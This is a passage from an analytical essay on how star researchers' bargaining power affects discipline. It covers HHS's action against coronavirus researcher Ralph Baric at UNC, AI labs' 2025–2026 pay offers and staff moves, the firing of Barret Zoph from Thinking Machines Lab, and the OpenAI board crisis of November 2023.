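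None of the staff quoted describes a professor threatening to leave, or a manager ordering them to back off because of a grant. Basbug and colleagues instead suggest that powerful people focus on their main goals and give little attention to anything else. A busy professor who ignores inspection reports would produce the same statistics as one whom administrators are afraid to lose. But a persistent inspector might be enough to deal with the busy professor, while the one administrators fear losing would require an enforcer who doesn't depend on the professor's overhead.

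### How to measure leniency

None of these studies measured whether grant income predicts lenient enforcement. A study that did would start with violations that inspectors had already recorded at many universities, then track how long staff gave the PI to fix each problem, whether they came back to check, and whether they imposed a penalty. It would compare similar violations in laboratories with similar hazards to see whether staff were gentler with PIs who brought in more overhead.

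Overhead would be a better measure than total funding, because foundations usually pay less of it than NIH does. If staff were equally patient with NIH-funded and foundation-funded PIs with the same budgets, prestige or inattention would be a more likely explanation than money.

The dates of outside offers would help researchers test whether the threat to leave weakens enforcement. If administrators fear losing a star, enforcement should soften when a rival makes an offer and tighten again if the rival withdraws it. Some universities already have much of the necessary information. Wisconsin, for example, has counted its counter-offers. Researchers would still have to match the offer files with inspection records. They would also need outside inspectors, unaware of each PI's funding, to check a sample of laboratories for violations that university staff had not recorded.

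## The University of North Carolina: when the funder turns against the star

The federal government pays professors' overhead, so it has no reason to worry about losing it and can act against scientists whom their own universities would hesitate to discipline. In 2025 and 2026 it acted against Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). In little more than a year he went from leading one of the state's best-funded laboratories to retirement.

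The government accused Baric of deceiving officials, not of running an unsafe laboratory, and the cabinet secretary responsible had attacked him in print before taking office. We can therefore learn a good deal from the case about how far a star's power depends on the sponsor, but much less about safety.

### What Baric brought to UNC

Baric joined UNC in 1986 and studied coronaviruses for decades when few others did. During the pandemic he helped develop the first COVID-19 treatment that US regulators approved, and helped test the Moderna vaccine. North Carolina gave him its highest civilian honour.

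The usual figure for his career funding, more than $200 million in NIH awards since 1986, comes from his critics. Lawyers suing UNC for his records wrote that NIH reports this total, according to a blog post, *NC Court Upholds Decision to Deny Access to COVID-19 Origins* (2026). They counted "projects and sub-projects", so they may have counted some money twice, and some of the total probably went to collaborators.

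Baric's largest recent award was $65 million from NIH in 2022. It went to a centre within READDI, a partnership he helped to found between UNC and private organisations to develop antiviral drugs. If the $65 million included overhead at 55% of all direct costs, UNC would receive about $23 million in overhead. The true figure was probably lower, because some direct costs earn no overhead. North Carolina's legislature gave READDI another $18 million that year, so UNC's financial interest in his field of research went beyond overhead.

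### How UNC defended his work

UNC lobbied for the kind of research Baric did. One of its lobbyists, Kelly Dockham, told The Assembly in March 2025 that she had talked to legislators for several years about the need for better antivirals. Richard Burr, a former US senator who had promoted pandemic preparedness in office, was also lobbying for UNC. Dockham expected support for Baric's virus research to continue but wondered whether she was being "too Pollyannaish". This was ordinary lobbying for research money, and there is no sign that UNC asked anyone to exempt Baric from a safety rule.

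The university also took his side in a dispute over what counts as gain-of-function research, a loose term for giving organisms abilities they don't have in nature. In a 2015 study, Baric took the gene for a protein that some coronaviruses use to infect human cells and spliced it into strains that lacked it. Critics called this gain-of-function research and said the risk of an escape outweighed the benefits. Baric said the study didn't meet NIH's definition. UNC said it did no gain-of-function research "as it is defined under current laws and regulations".

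The longest fight was over Baric's records. He had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where doctors first identified COVID-19. Scientists and intelligence agencies have not settled whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory. The campaign group US Right to Know sent UNC a series of requests for records about Baric and the institute between July 2020 and October 2021, according to the *Referee's Report* that Hunter (2024) wrote for the court that heard the group's lawsuit.

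UNC released more than 130,000 pages but withheld 5,205 documents, citing a state law that protects competitive university research. The state Court of Appeals ruled in UNC's favour on 7 January 2026 (Carolina Journal, *Top NC court urged to take public records case linked to COVID*). In June the state's Supreme Court declined to take the case (Weston, 2026, *State supreme court declined to review COVID-19 origin lawsuit targeting UNC-Chapel Hill*).

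It is hard to say whether UNC would have fought as long for a less prominent scientist, because few professors attract requests on this scale. UNC also had reason to defend the exemption whoever was involved, since a defeat could have exposed other researchers' unpublished work. It was more forthcoming with the state legislature, handing over records about Baric in 2025 when the speaker of the state House, Destin Hall, asked for them on behalf of a powerful committee. We don't know whether these included the documents UNC had withheld from US Right to Know.

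### From lost grants to retirement

The first steps against Baric happened out of public view. The journalist Paul Thacker reported in April 2026 that NIH had removed Baric from all his grants in 2025 and that UNC had put him on leave the same year (Thacker 2026). Thacker is openly hostile to Baric and relies partly on unnamed officials. The Assembly later mentioned the leave, but cited only Thacker's report for it.

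Thacker also claims in *NIH Has Removed World's "Foremost Coronavirus Biologist" from All Grants* (2026) that UNC failed to cooperate when NIH tried to gather emails and facts about Baric's research. UNC did cooperate with at least one federal inquiry. On 10 April 2026, Baric gave a voluntary interview to staff of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, chaired by Rand Paul, one of Baric's fiercest critics. In the committee's *Transcribed Interview of Dr. Ralph Baric* (2026), a staff member thanks Baric's team for providing documents.

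On 7 May 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, proposed banning Baric from federal research money. It alleged "deceptive" communications with officials at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most work on viruses. Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders* describes the proposal and the allegation, citing a report in Science. HHS also suspended his funding, according to the *NIH Vigils Newsletter* (2026) from 27 UNIHTED, a group that campaigns in support of NIH.

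Science published the news on 12 May. The same day, UNC's public health dean and Baric's department chair told staff that Baric would retire in June. They praised his vaccines, treatments and teaching but gave no reason for the retirement, according to The Assembly. Baric told Science that he would fight the accusations, probably with UNC's help. Retirement would not have ended the case, since debarment applies to a person rather than a job.

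### How debarment works

Debarment excludes a person or organisation from federal grants and contracts for a set period. HHS explained the procedure when it referred Harvard University for possible exclusion. A suspension lasts while the government completes another action, such as a debarment case. Debarment is a final judgement that someone is not responsible enough to do business with the government. Both apply across all federal agencies, so a scientist whom HHS excludes cannot get funding from the Department of Defense instead.

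HHS often uses debarment against scientists who have faked results. The Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in HHS-funded research, found it more likely than not that Ryan Evanoff had intentionally falsified or fabricated DNA sequences in his research records. His debarment runs until June 2028. Under milder penalties, several scientists in the office's *PHS Administrative Action Report* (2026), a list of current sanctions, can still receive federal money if someone supervises or certifies their work.

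A closer precedent is Peter Daszak, who worked with Baric on a 2018 proposal to study bat coronaviruses and ran EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan institute. HHS suspended him on 21 May 2024 and proposed his debarment (*Action Referral Memorandum*, 2024). It said that EcoHealth had supervised its grant recipients poorly, filed progress reports late and failed to tell NIH when viruses grew beyond a permitted threshold in Wuhan. EcoHealth contested this, but The Hill reported that the Republican chairman and the leading Democrat of the House committee investigating the pandemic both criticised the nonprofit.

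HHS completed Daszak's case in January 2025, nearly eight months after suspending him (HHS, *Action Referral Memorandum*, 2025). If Baric's case took as long, HHS would not decide it until January 2027. Neither The Assembly nor Scientific American reports a final decision. A suspension cuts off money immediately, so a scientist can lose his grants and the influence that comes with them long before anyone rules on the evidence.

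### Was there a case against Baric?

The allegation is hard to assess because neither The Assembly nor Scientific American describes the messages that HHS considers deceptive. The Senate interview covers a related dispute over Baric's 2015 paper, which didn't acknowledge support from the US Agency for International Development until 2020, although Daszak had asked for the acknowledgment before publication. Baric denied trying to hide the money and told the committee's staff, "I don't know why I would have any interest in doing that".

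He also said that when he met NIH officials in February 2020, they asked him for copies of research records that the agency was supposed to have reviewed years earlier, because they didn't know where their own copies were. If HHS's case depends on what Baric told NIH in those years, gaps in the agency's files could make it harder to prove or refute. The gaps also suggest that NIH had not watched one of its most prominent grantees very closely.

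The American Society for Microbiology objected to the proposed ban in a statement on 15 May. It said that debarment needs clear evidence of significant wrongdoing and a transparent process free of political influence, and that the government should publish its findings and reasoning (ASM, 2026). The society represents scientists who depend on federal grants, so it has an interest in making them hard to take away. But it also supported strong oversight of federally funded research, and in calling for published findings it asked for little more than HHS had already done in Evanoff's case.

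There were good reasons to worry about politics. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who runs HHS, had written in a 2023 book that Baric was "the archetype" for how China gets American-funded scientists to transfer bioweapons technology to its military. Even a fair-minded official would find it awkward to clear someone the head of the department had accused of this. A similar problem arose in 2026 in another debarment dispute, which involved the National Academies. The lawyer David Robbins said such cases get complicated when the president offers what looks like a conclusion, according to Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension and* (2026).

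NIH's leadership was also turning away from Baric's field. By mid-May 2026 the administration had pushed out eight of NIAID's top ten officials, and NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wanted NIAID to do less work on biodefence and pandemic preparedness. In July, *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* (Houghton and Allen, 2026) cited scientists who said the arrests of two other virologists over imported samples were part of a campaign of harassment.

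The government had also charged David Morens, a former adviser to NIAID's long-time director Anthony Fauci, and Scientific American described his case and Baric's as part of the same scrutiny. Carlson and Stein (2026) report in *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* that Morens pleaded guilty in August 2026 to breaking federal law by trying to conceal emails. His plea is not evidence about Baric's honesty, but it is a reason not to dismiss the allegation against Baric just because his political opponents made it.

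### What happened to his bargaining power

If Thacker is right about the grants, NIH removed most of Baric's financial leverage before HHS proposed the ban. Once NIH had taken Baric off his grants, UNC could no longer lose them if he left. UNC may even have kept the overhead, because it could have proposed other scientists to lead the projects, as UC San Diego did after Paul Aisen left, though NIH would have had to agree.

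The suspension also weakened any threat by Baric to leave. Aisen was valuable to USC because his sponsors were willing to follow him, but a university that hired Baric could not have collected federal overhead on his work while he was excluded, though companies and foundations could still have paid him. Baric was in his early seventies, and there is no sign that another university was trying to hire him, so he may have had few outside options even before the suspension.

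UNC's reported decision to put Baric on leave in the same year fits the idea that his grants had protected him, but NIH may have pressed UNC to act, or UNC may have had concerns of its own. UNC also faced 18 investigations by the same administration into alleged race discrimination and antisemitism, which it settled in October 2026 (Singh and Hay, 2026, *University of North Carolina settles federal probes by Trump administration*). The deal let it keep its federal funding, according to Law360's *UNC Settles Fed Probe Over Admissions, Antisemitism*. Nothing links those investigations to Baric, but a university with all its federal money at risk has less freedom to defend one professor.

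UNC still gave Baric legal help. At the Senate interview, one of the university's own lawyers and one from the firm DLA Piper both said they represented him as well as UNC. On Thacker's account, Baric had already lost his grants by then, so a wish to keep the overhead from them can't explain the help. UNC had its own reputation to protect, much as UCLA did when it paid for Patrick Harran's defence. Sharing lawyers with Baric also gave the university some influence over how he answered questions about work it had approved.

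### The laboratory's safety

HHS's reported allegation concerns what Baric told officials, not how his staff handled viruses. By his own account, his laboratory was stricter than most. Its most secure rooms had back-up fans and power, and staff wore full body suits, double gloves and hoods supplied with filtered air. In a 2021 email to Daszak, he criticised the Wuhan institute for using weaker containment.

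There is also a little evidence from UNC's safety staff. In June 2020 the university's biosafety officer, Garry Coulson, reported an incident in Baric's laboratory to NIH, in a form that the activist group Judicial Watch (2022) obtained. The incident happened on a Saturday and he reported it on the Monday. This shows a biosafety officer reporting on one of UNC's most valuable scientists at the height of his fame, though one prompt report can't show that the laboratory was safe.

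The action against Baric also did not identify anything his laboratory could fix. When NIH threatened Wisconsin's grant in 2013, it named the rules it wanted changed and let the work resume once the university had changed them. Removing a scientist over past communications may punish dishonesty, if there was any, but it doesn't improve containment. NIH relies on university staff to report accidents, so the action could even make oversight harder if other universities conclude that a hostile administration will use whatever they disclose against them.

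## Pay offers and moves between AI companies, 2025–2026

NIH could take away most of Ralph Baric's bargaining power because it paid for his research. AI companies pay their researchers themselves, so no outside sponsor can take away a star researcher's power in the same way. That power depends mostly on what rivals will offer, and in 2025 Meta began making offers on the scale of professional athletes' contracts.

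### The offers, and which figures Meta disputes

In June 2025 Meta set up a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, after its latest model had a lukewarm reception. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recruited for it personally. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in yearly pay (Nolan 2025, *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*). He also claimed that none of his best people had accepted (Nolan 2025).

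Larger pay figures followed. The newsletter article *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* lists several, and MacLellan's *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (2025) discusses the largest.

| Reported offer | Where the figure comes from | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | Altman | Disputed: its technology chief told employees that $100 million was the total pay of some new hires, not a signing bonus |
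| Up to $300 million over four years | Wired | Disputed: a spokesperson said such statements were false |
| $1.5 billion over at least six years for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab | Press reports | Disputed |

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that the company did offer some packages of $100 million, but only for a small number of leadership roles. MacLellan reported that multiple sources confirmed signing bonuses of that size. Altman is not a neutral witness, because he was competing with Meta for these people, and Meta presumably had to reassure employees who earned far less.

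Bloomberg reported that Meta offered Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, a package of $200 million over several years. Most people Meta approached were probably offered much less. Deedy Das, an investor, told Fortune that Zuckerberg had offered several potential hires at least $2 million a year.

Much of the pay in the headline offers is in Meta shares rather than cash. Employees typically have to meet performance conditions to receive the shares, which may take more than four years to vest, or become their property. Someone who leaves early may forfeit any shares that haven't vested.

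### How employers tried to keep people

OpenAI was already paying to keep its researchers before Meta's campaign. Nolan cites a Reuters report that the company offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and equity worth more than $20 million to people who might otherwise join Safe Superintelligence, a startup run by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's stock-based pay grew more than fivefold in 2024 to $4.4 billion, which exceeded its revenue.

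Meta then hired ten people from OpenAI. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that executives were "recalibrating" pay and looking for other ways to reward the most valued employees.

According to MacLellan, Altman, Dario Amodei of the rival AI company Anthropic and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD said they would not match poaching offers. Such a policy makes sense because matching one person's offer encourages everyone else to seek one. But OpenAI raised pay more generally, so Meta's offers evidently strengthened the bargaining position of even some researchers who never received one.

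In October 2025 OpenAI also let employees sell shares to investors. More than 600 employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares, and 75 reached the limit of $30 million per person, according to the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. Such sales reward employees who stayed, but someone who has sold $30 million in shares can also afford to leave.

### The moves of 2026

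The table lists some of the most prominent moves of the year.

| Month | Who | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI |
| June | Noam Shazeer | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| June | John Jumper | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| July | Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI (reported) |
| August | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le | Google | Discovery Loop, their own startup |
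| August | Barret Zoph | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| September | Andrew Tulloch | Meta | Unknown |

Shazeer jointly led Google's work on its Gemini models and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team back from his startup, Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

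Tulloch turned Meta down in 2025, then joined it late that year. Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* reports that he has decided to leave after less than a year, either to found a company or to join Anthropic. If the $1.5 billion figure was roughly right, a six-year package of that size did not keep him at Meta for a full year.

The pattern is similar for ordinary researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In mid-2023 it hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports these figures from the data company Zeki. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

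It is less clear whether Meta's spending worked. Zeki found that Meta hired three people for each one it lost in 2025. But Seerning cites figures from another company, People in AI, that show Meta hired 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785. The counts cover different periods and jobs, and neither is exact because both rely on public information such as LinkedIn profiles.

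### Why one researcher can be worth so much

Mealha writes in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* that perhaps only a few hundred people can build the most advanced AI systems at scale. A training run for one of these systems may use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Seerning writes that training a leading model can easily cost more than $100 million. If a bad setting ruins a run, a few wasted days can cost more than 100 million yuan (roughly $14 million) in electricity and hardware. An experienced researcher may prevent such a failure or notice it sooner.

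These figures are a commentator's estimates rather than a company's accounts, but they allow a rough check. A package of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year. To justify that, a researcher would have to prevent more than five failures of the estimated size every year, which seems unlikely.

Saving computing power is a better explanation. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, an average of about $175 billion each. The $75 million is about 0.04% of that average. Much of the equipment serves customers rather than research, but a method that makes training even slightly more efficient could still save enough to cover its inventor's pay.

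Companies also pay to keep a person away from competitors. Seerning argues that companies base their bids on how much they would lose if a rival employed the researcher. A small lead could be worth a great deal. The economist Ajay Agrawal told MacLellan that one model may end up with most of the market, as Google did in internet search, and that the leading model improves further because its users' ratings help train it.

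An AI company's exit loss differs from a university's because the researcher's work at a rival can also reduce the company's profits. When Paul Aisen moved to USC, UC San Diego lost his programme, but his research at USC did UC San Diego no further harm. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $100 million a year to an AI company, and the same work at a rival would reduce the company's profits by $50 million a year. The exit loss is then $150 million a year, minus the researcher's pay.

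A company that hires a rival's researcher also gains knowledge. The law protects trade secrets, but a researcher who changes jobs can't forget which approaches failed. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates.

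When a star researcher leaves, colleagues may follow. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman out of the company, and making the threat together gave them far more power than any of them had alone.

Investors also notice when stars leave. The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell more than 4% on the day it announced Jeff Dean's departure. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) attributes the fall to the reshuffle. But Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind in the same announcement, so the fall does not measure how much investors valued Dean.

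A smaller company may not survive losing its star researchers. Seerning writes that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and that Disney's opening bid for some of its remaining technology licences was $20 million. Google had paid over a hundred times as much for a deal whose main attraction was the people. Shazeer's departure may not have caused the bankruptcy, since chatbot companies fail for many reasons and Character.AI received a large licence fee when he left.

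### What researchers want besides money

Axios reports that top researchers say they also care about access to computing power, influence over what their company builds, and freedom to use the technical approach they prefer. Chips are the scarce resource at AI companies, and access to them is comparable to the laboratory a university may include in a retention package.

Even well-funded startups struggle to get enough chips. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, explain that Nvidia, the main supplier, gives priority to the established companies because they buy so many. The startups have few customers to serve, so they can devote most of their chips to research, but they may still have too few for the experiments their staff want to run.

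Influence and freedom seem to have mattered at DeepMind. Several current and former employees told Nolan that the laboratory now concentrates on improving and selling Gemini, at the expense of the open-ended research that attracted many of them. DeepMind also tightened its publication rules in 2025 and introduced a six-month embargo on some papers. The same employees also mentioned rivals' cash, low morale and the prospect of getting shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public, so these motives are hard to separate.

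A pay rise could not have addressed Dean's reason for leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Dean said working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. Google remained on good terms with him and invested in his startup. Weng said being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job.

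Demands for more chips or more say over what the company builds affect safety more directly than demands for pay. A company can usually pay one researcher more without weakening its safety tests. But if it promises a star more chips, it may have to take them from another team, possibly one that tests models for dangerous behaviour. A star who wins more say over what the company builds may also gain power over decisions that safety staff are supposed to check. Researchers can also use their bargaining power to ask for more caution, and some choose their employer partly because of its attitude to safety.

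### Non-compete agreements in California and Britain

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. California law voids nearly all such agreements, except for people who sell their share of a business. Most leading American AI companies are based in California, so a researcher can resign from one and start at another the next day.

British courts enforce non-compete agreements that go no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's business. British employers can also write long notice periods into contracts and pay people to stay at home until the period ends. London-based DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to non-compete agreements of six to twelve months and pays their full salary during that time.

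A long wait before joining a rival weakens a researcher's threat to leave. Their knowledge will be up to a year old when they start, so the rival may offer less or hire somebody else. The employer also has less to fear, because its current methods will be partly out of date by the time the rival learns them. But the employer loses the researcher's work at once and must keep paying their salary during the wait, so a star who doesn't mind a paid year off still has considerable leverage.

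These agreements have not preserved DeepMind's lead in hiring. According to Zeki, DeepMind made 49% of major AI companies' research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. These figures don't measure departures, so the agreements may still have slowed them, and may also have discouraged some people from joining.

Employers in California have to rely on money instead. Unvested shares give people a reason to stay, and some contracts require employees who leave early to repay part of a signing bonus. These terms are weaker than a legal ban because a rival can cover whatever a new hire forfeits. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have offered some researchers shares that vest within months, which makes an offer more attractive but gives the researcher less reason to stay afterwards.

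### Barret Zoph and Thinking Machines Lab

Barret Zoph's departure from Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026 is the clearest test of whether a rival's offer protects a star from discipline. Zoph was a co-founder of the startup and its chief technology officer. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded the company, and about 20 OpenAI employees followed her there. Investors valued it at about $12 billion in 2025.

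The reasons for his departure are disputed. According to WIRED's *Thinking Machines Cofounder’s Office Relationship Preceded His Termination*, the startup's leaders confronted Zoph in the summer of 2025 over an alleged relationship with another employee, who had a leadership role in a different department. The Wall Street Journal's sources described the employee as a junior colleague who did not report to him. They said that Zoph at first denied the relationship but that both people later confirmed it.

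The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* summarises the Journal's account, in which Zoph took a break from work and returned in July to a technical role with fewer responsibilities, and Murati became concerned about his productivity. Zoph told the Journal that managers commonly go back to technical work. He said he did technical work for two months, contributed to several projects, and later took time off because of an illness and a death in his family.

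On 12 January, Zoph and two others met Murati and argued that Zoph should have more power to make decisions. According to the Journal, she responded by asking why he had not been doing his job. She fired him on 14 January. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, reported that she told staff the reason was "unethical conduct".

About an hour after Murati announced that he had left, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that OpenAI had hired him, along with Metz and Schoenholz. She added that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

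Zoph denies the startup's account. He told the Journal that the startup fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". He said it had never given him poor performance or unethical conduct as a reason, and called any suggestion that it had "false and defamatory". In a memo to OpenAI staff, Simo wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics, and that he had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving.

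A source told WIRED that Murati fired Zoph over problems that followed the alleged misconduct, before she knew he was going to OpenAI (WIRED's *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*). This account and Simo's could both be true, because Zoph could have said he might leave without saying where. WIRED also reports that the startup raised concerns internally about whether he had shared confidential information with competitors. This is only an allegation, and Zoph did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment.

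On either account, OpenAI's offer did not stop Murati from firing her Thinking Machines co-founder. If the startup's version is right, she dismissed him when he could easily find work elsewhere and the company was trying to raise money at a much higher valuation.

If Zoph's version is right, the case is weaker evidence about the threat of leaving. Once a star has decided to go, discipline barely raises the chance of losing him (*p* in the model of enforcement), so the employer loses little by firing him. It might even become stricter, because it no longer needs his goodwill and may want to give staff and investors its own account of his departure.

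If the startup was lenient with Zoph, it was more likely in the months before January. It confronted him in the summer but kept him as chief technology officer, at least in title, for about half a year. Meta was trying to hire the startup's researchers that summer, so the startup had reason to avoid losing a co-founder. But a relationship with someone who doesn't report to you may not deserve dismissal, and a reduced role, if it was a penalty, might have been proportionate. To judge whether the startup was lenient, we would need to know how it treated less valuable employees in similar situations.

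OpenAI's offer probably did more to soften the consequences for Zoph. He had a new job the same day, and two colleagues moved with him. In August he became a vice president of research at DeepMind, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). This outcome was right if the allegations were false or minor, because otherwise a former employer could ruin someone's career with an unproven claim. But if they were serious, being fired was little deterrent to someone rivals wanted so much.

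OpenAI may have had good reason to dismiss the concerns, but it also had an interest in doing so. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that people were leaving Thinking Machines for "insane packages", and suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising. NIH can ask about misconduct before it lets a grant follow a scientist to a new university, but nobody outside the two companies has to approve a move between AI laboratories.

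The case is about personal conduct, performance and perhaps confidentiality. Nobody accused Zoph of breaking a rule meant to make AI systems safe.

### What the offers don't prove

Pay is good evidence of bargaining power, but no researcher in these offers and moves is recorded as having used an offer to escape a safety rule. A company that can pay to keep a star, as Wisconsin did with its counter-offers, has less need to be lenient. But a manager who knows what it would cost to replace a star may hesitate to overrule them, and pay data would not show that hesitation.

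Many people refused offers. Palazzolo reports in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* that Meta made large offers to several Thinking Machines researchers in the summer of 2025, and that all of them declined. Meta also failed to recruit Noam Brown from OpenAI and Koray Kavukcuoglu from Google, who took charge of DeepMind a year later. Agrawal said that some researchers refused because they expected their shares in a smaller company to be worth more than the offer, and others because they believed in their employer's mission.

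Researchers who refuse an offer still have bargaining power, because their employer now knows that a rival wants them and has to consider that another offer may come. Tulloch's refusal lasted only a few months. But someone who stays for the mission is less likely to threaten to leave over a safety rule, especially if safety is part of that mission.

The premium may also shrink, because it depends on companies having money to spend. Seerning notes that the large cloud companies are increasingly borrowing to fund their data centres. If investors become less willing to lend, companies could cut pay.

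AI may also reduce the premium. Axios reports that some researchers think they have only a limited time to profit from their expertise, because AI systems may eventually do more of the work of developing new models. Some of the stars are working on such systems. Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later generations of AI, and Dean says his startup's general approach is to "automate the experimental loop", according to Search Engine Roundtable.

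Automation might at first raise the premium companies pay for star researchers. If a researcher directing AI systems can do the work of a team, the company loses more than it used to when that researcher leaves. The premium would then fall only when the systems can also choose which experiments are worth running, or when many more people have learned to direct them.

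## OpenAI in November 2023: a threat to leave that reversed a board

The researchers whom Meta and its rivals tried to recruit in 2025 and 2026 mostly bargained individually. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, almost the entire staff threatened to leave together. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats.

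Altman was an executive rather than a researcher, so his power depended on whether the researchers would follow him. OpenAI had designed its board to put the mission above money. The board did not present his dismissal as a decision about safety, but the same directors would have had to act if he had ignored a serious danger.

### A board with no duty to make a profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a company that could take investors' money.

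The nonprofit's board controlled the company, as OpenAI (2019) explained. Investors and employees could profit only up to a limit, which was 100 times their investment for the first investors. They all signed agreements that the mission came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

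The directors therefore had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and no duty to maximise profit. Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion, had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology. It could also veto some major decisions, such as a merger, according to court documents described by GeekWire.

### The five days

On Friday 17 November the board's six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three independent directors all voted to dismiss Altman (Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026)).

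The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that this had made its job harder (OpenAI (2023)). It gave no examples. It made the technology chief, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers. Microsoft heard the news only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

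On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that Altman could join. OpenAI's board considered a merger with Anthropic, a rival company whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever described the idea under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the merger, but the other directors were more receptive. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

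On Sunday the board refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them.

On Monday the employees sent the board a letter demanding that every director resign, that the board appoint two new independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. They said they would otherwise soon leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone (Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, including Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out and were ready to test whether the staff would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI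 board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

On Tuesday Altman and the directors negotiated over a new board, and Altman texted Microsoft executives about candidates. Nadella later testified that he had objected to two people because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. GeekWire reported that he said Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored his advice. OpenAI announced Altman's return on Tuesday night. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him.

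The employees did not get everything they had asked for. One of the directors they wanted gone stayed, and neither Altman nor Brockman immediately got his board seat back. The new board commissioned an outside review of the dismissal, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the review ended.

### What each side stood to lose

The table shows what a move to Microsoft would have cost the main parties.

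| Party | Likely loss | What would have reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | A pending sale of their shares, and shares that had not yet vested | Microsoft's plan to match their pay and unvested shares |
| Independent directors | The nonprofit's control over the people building the technology | They held no shares, so they would have lost no money |
| Microsoft | Much of the value of its investment, and about $25 billion to take on the staff | It would have kept the people and its licence |
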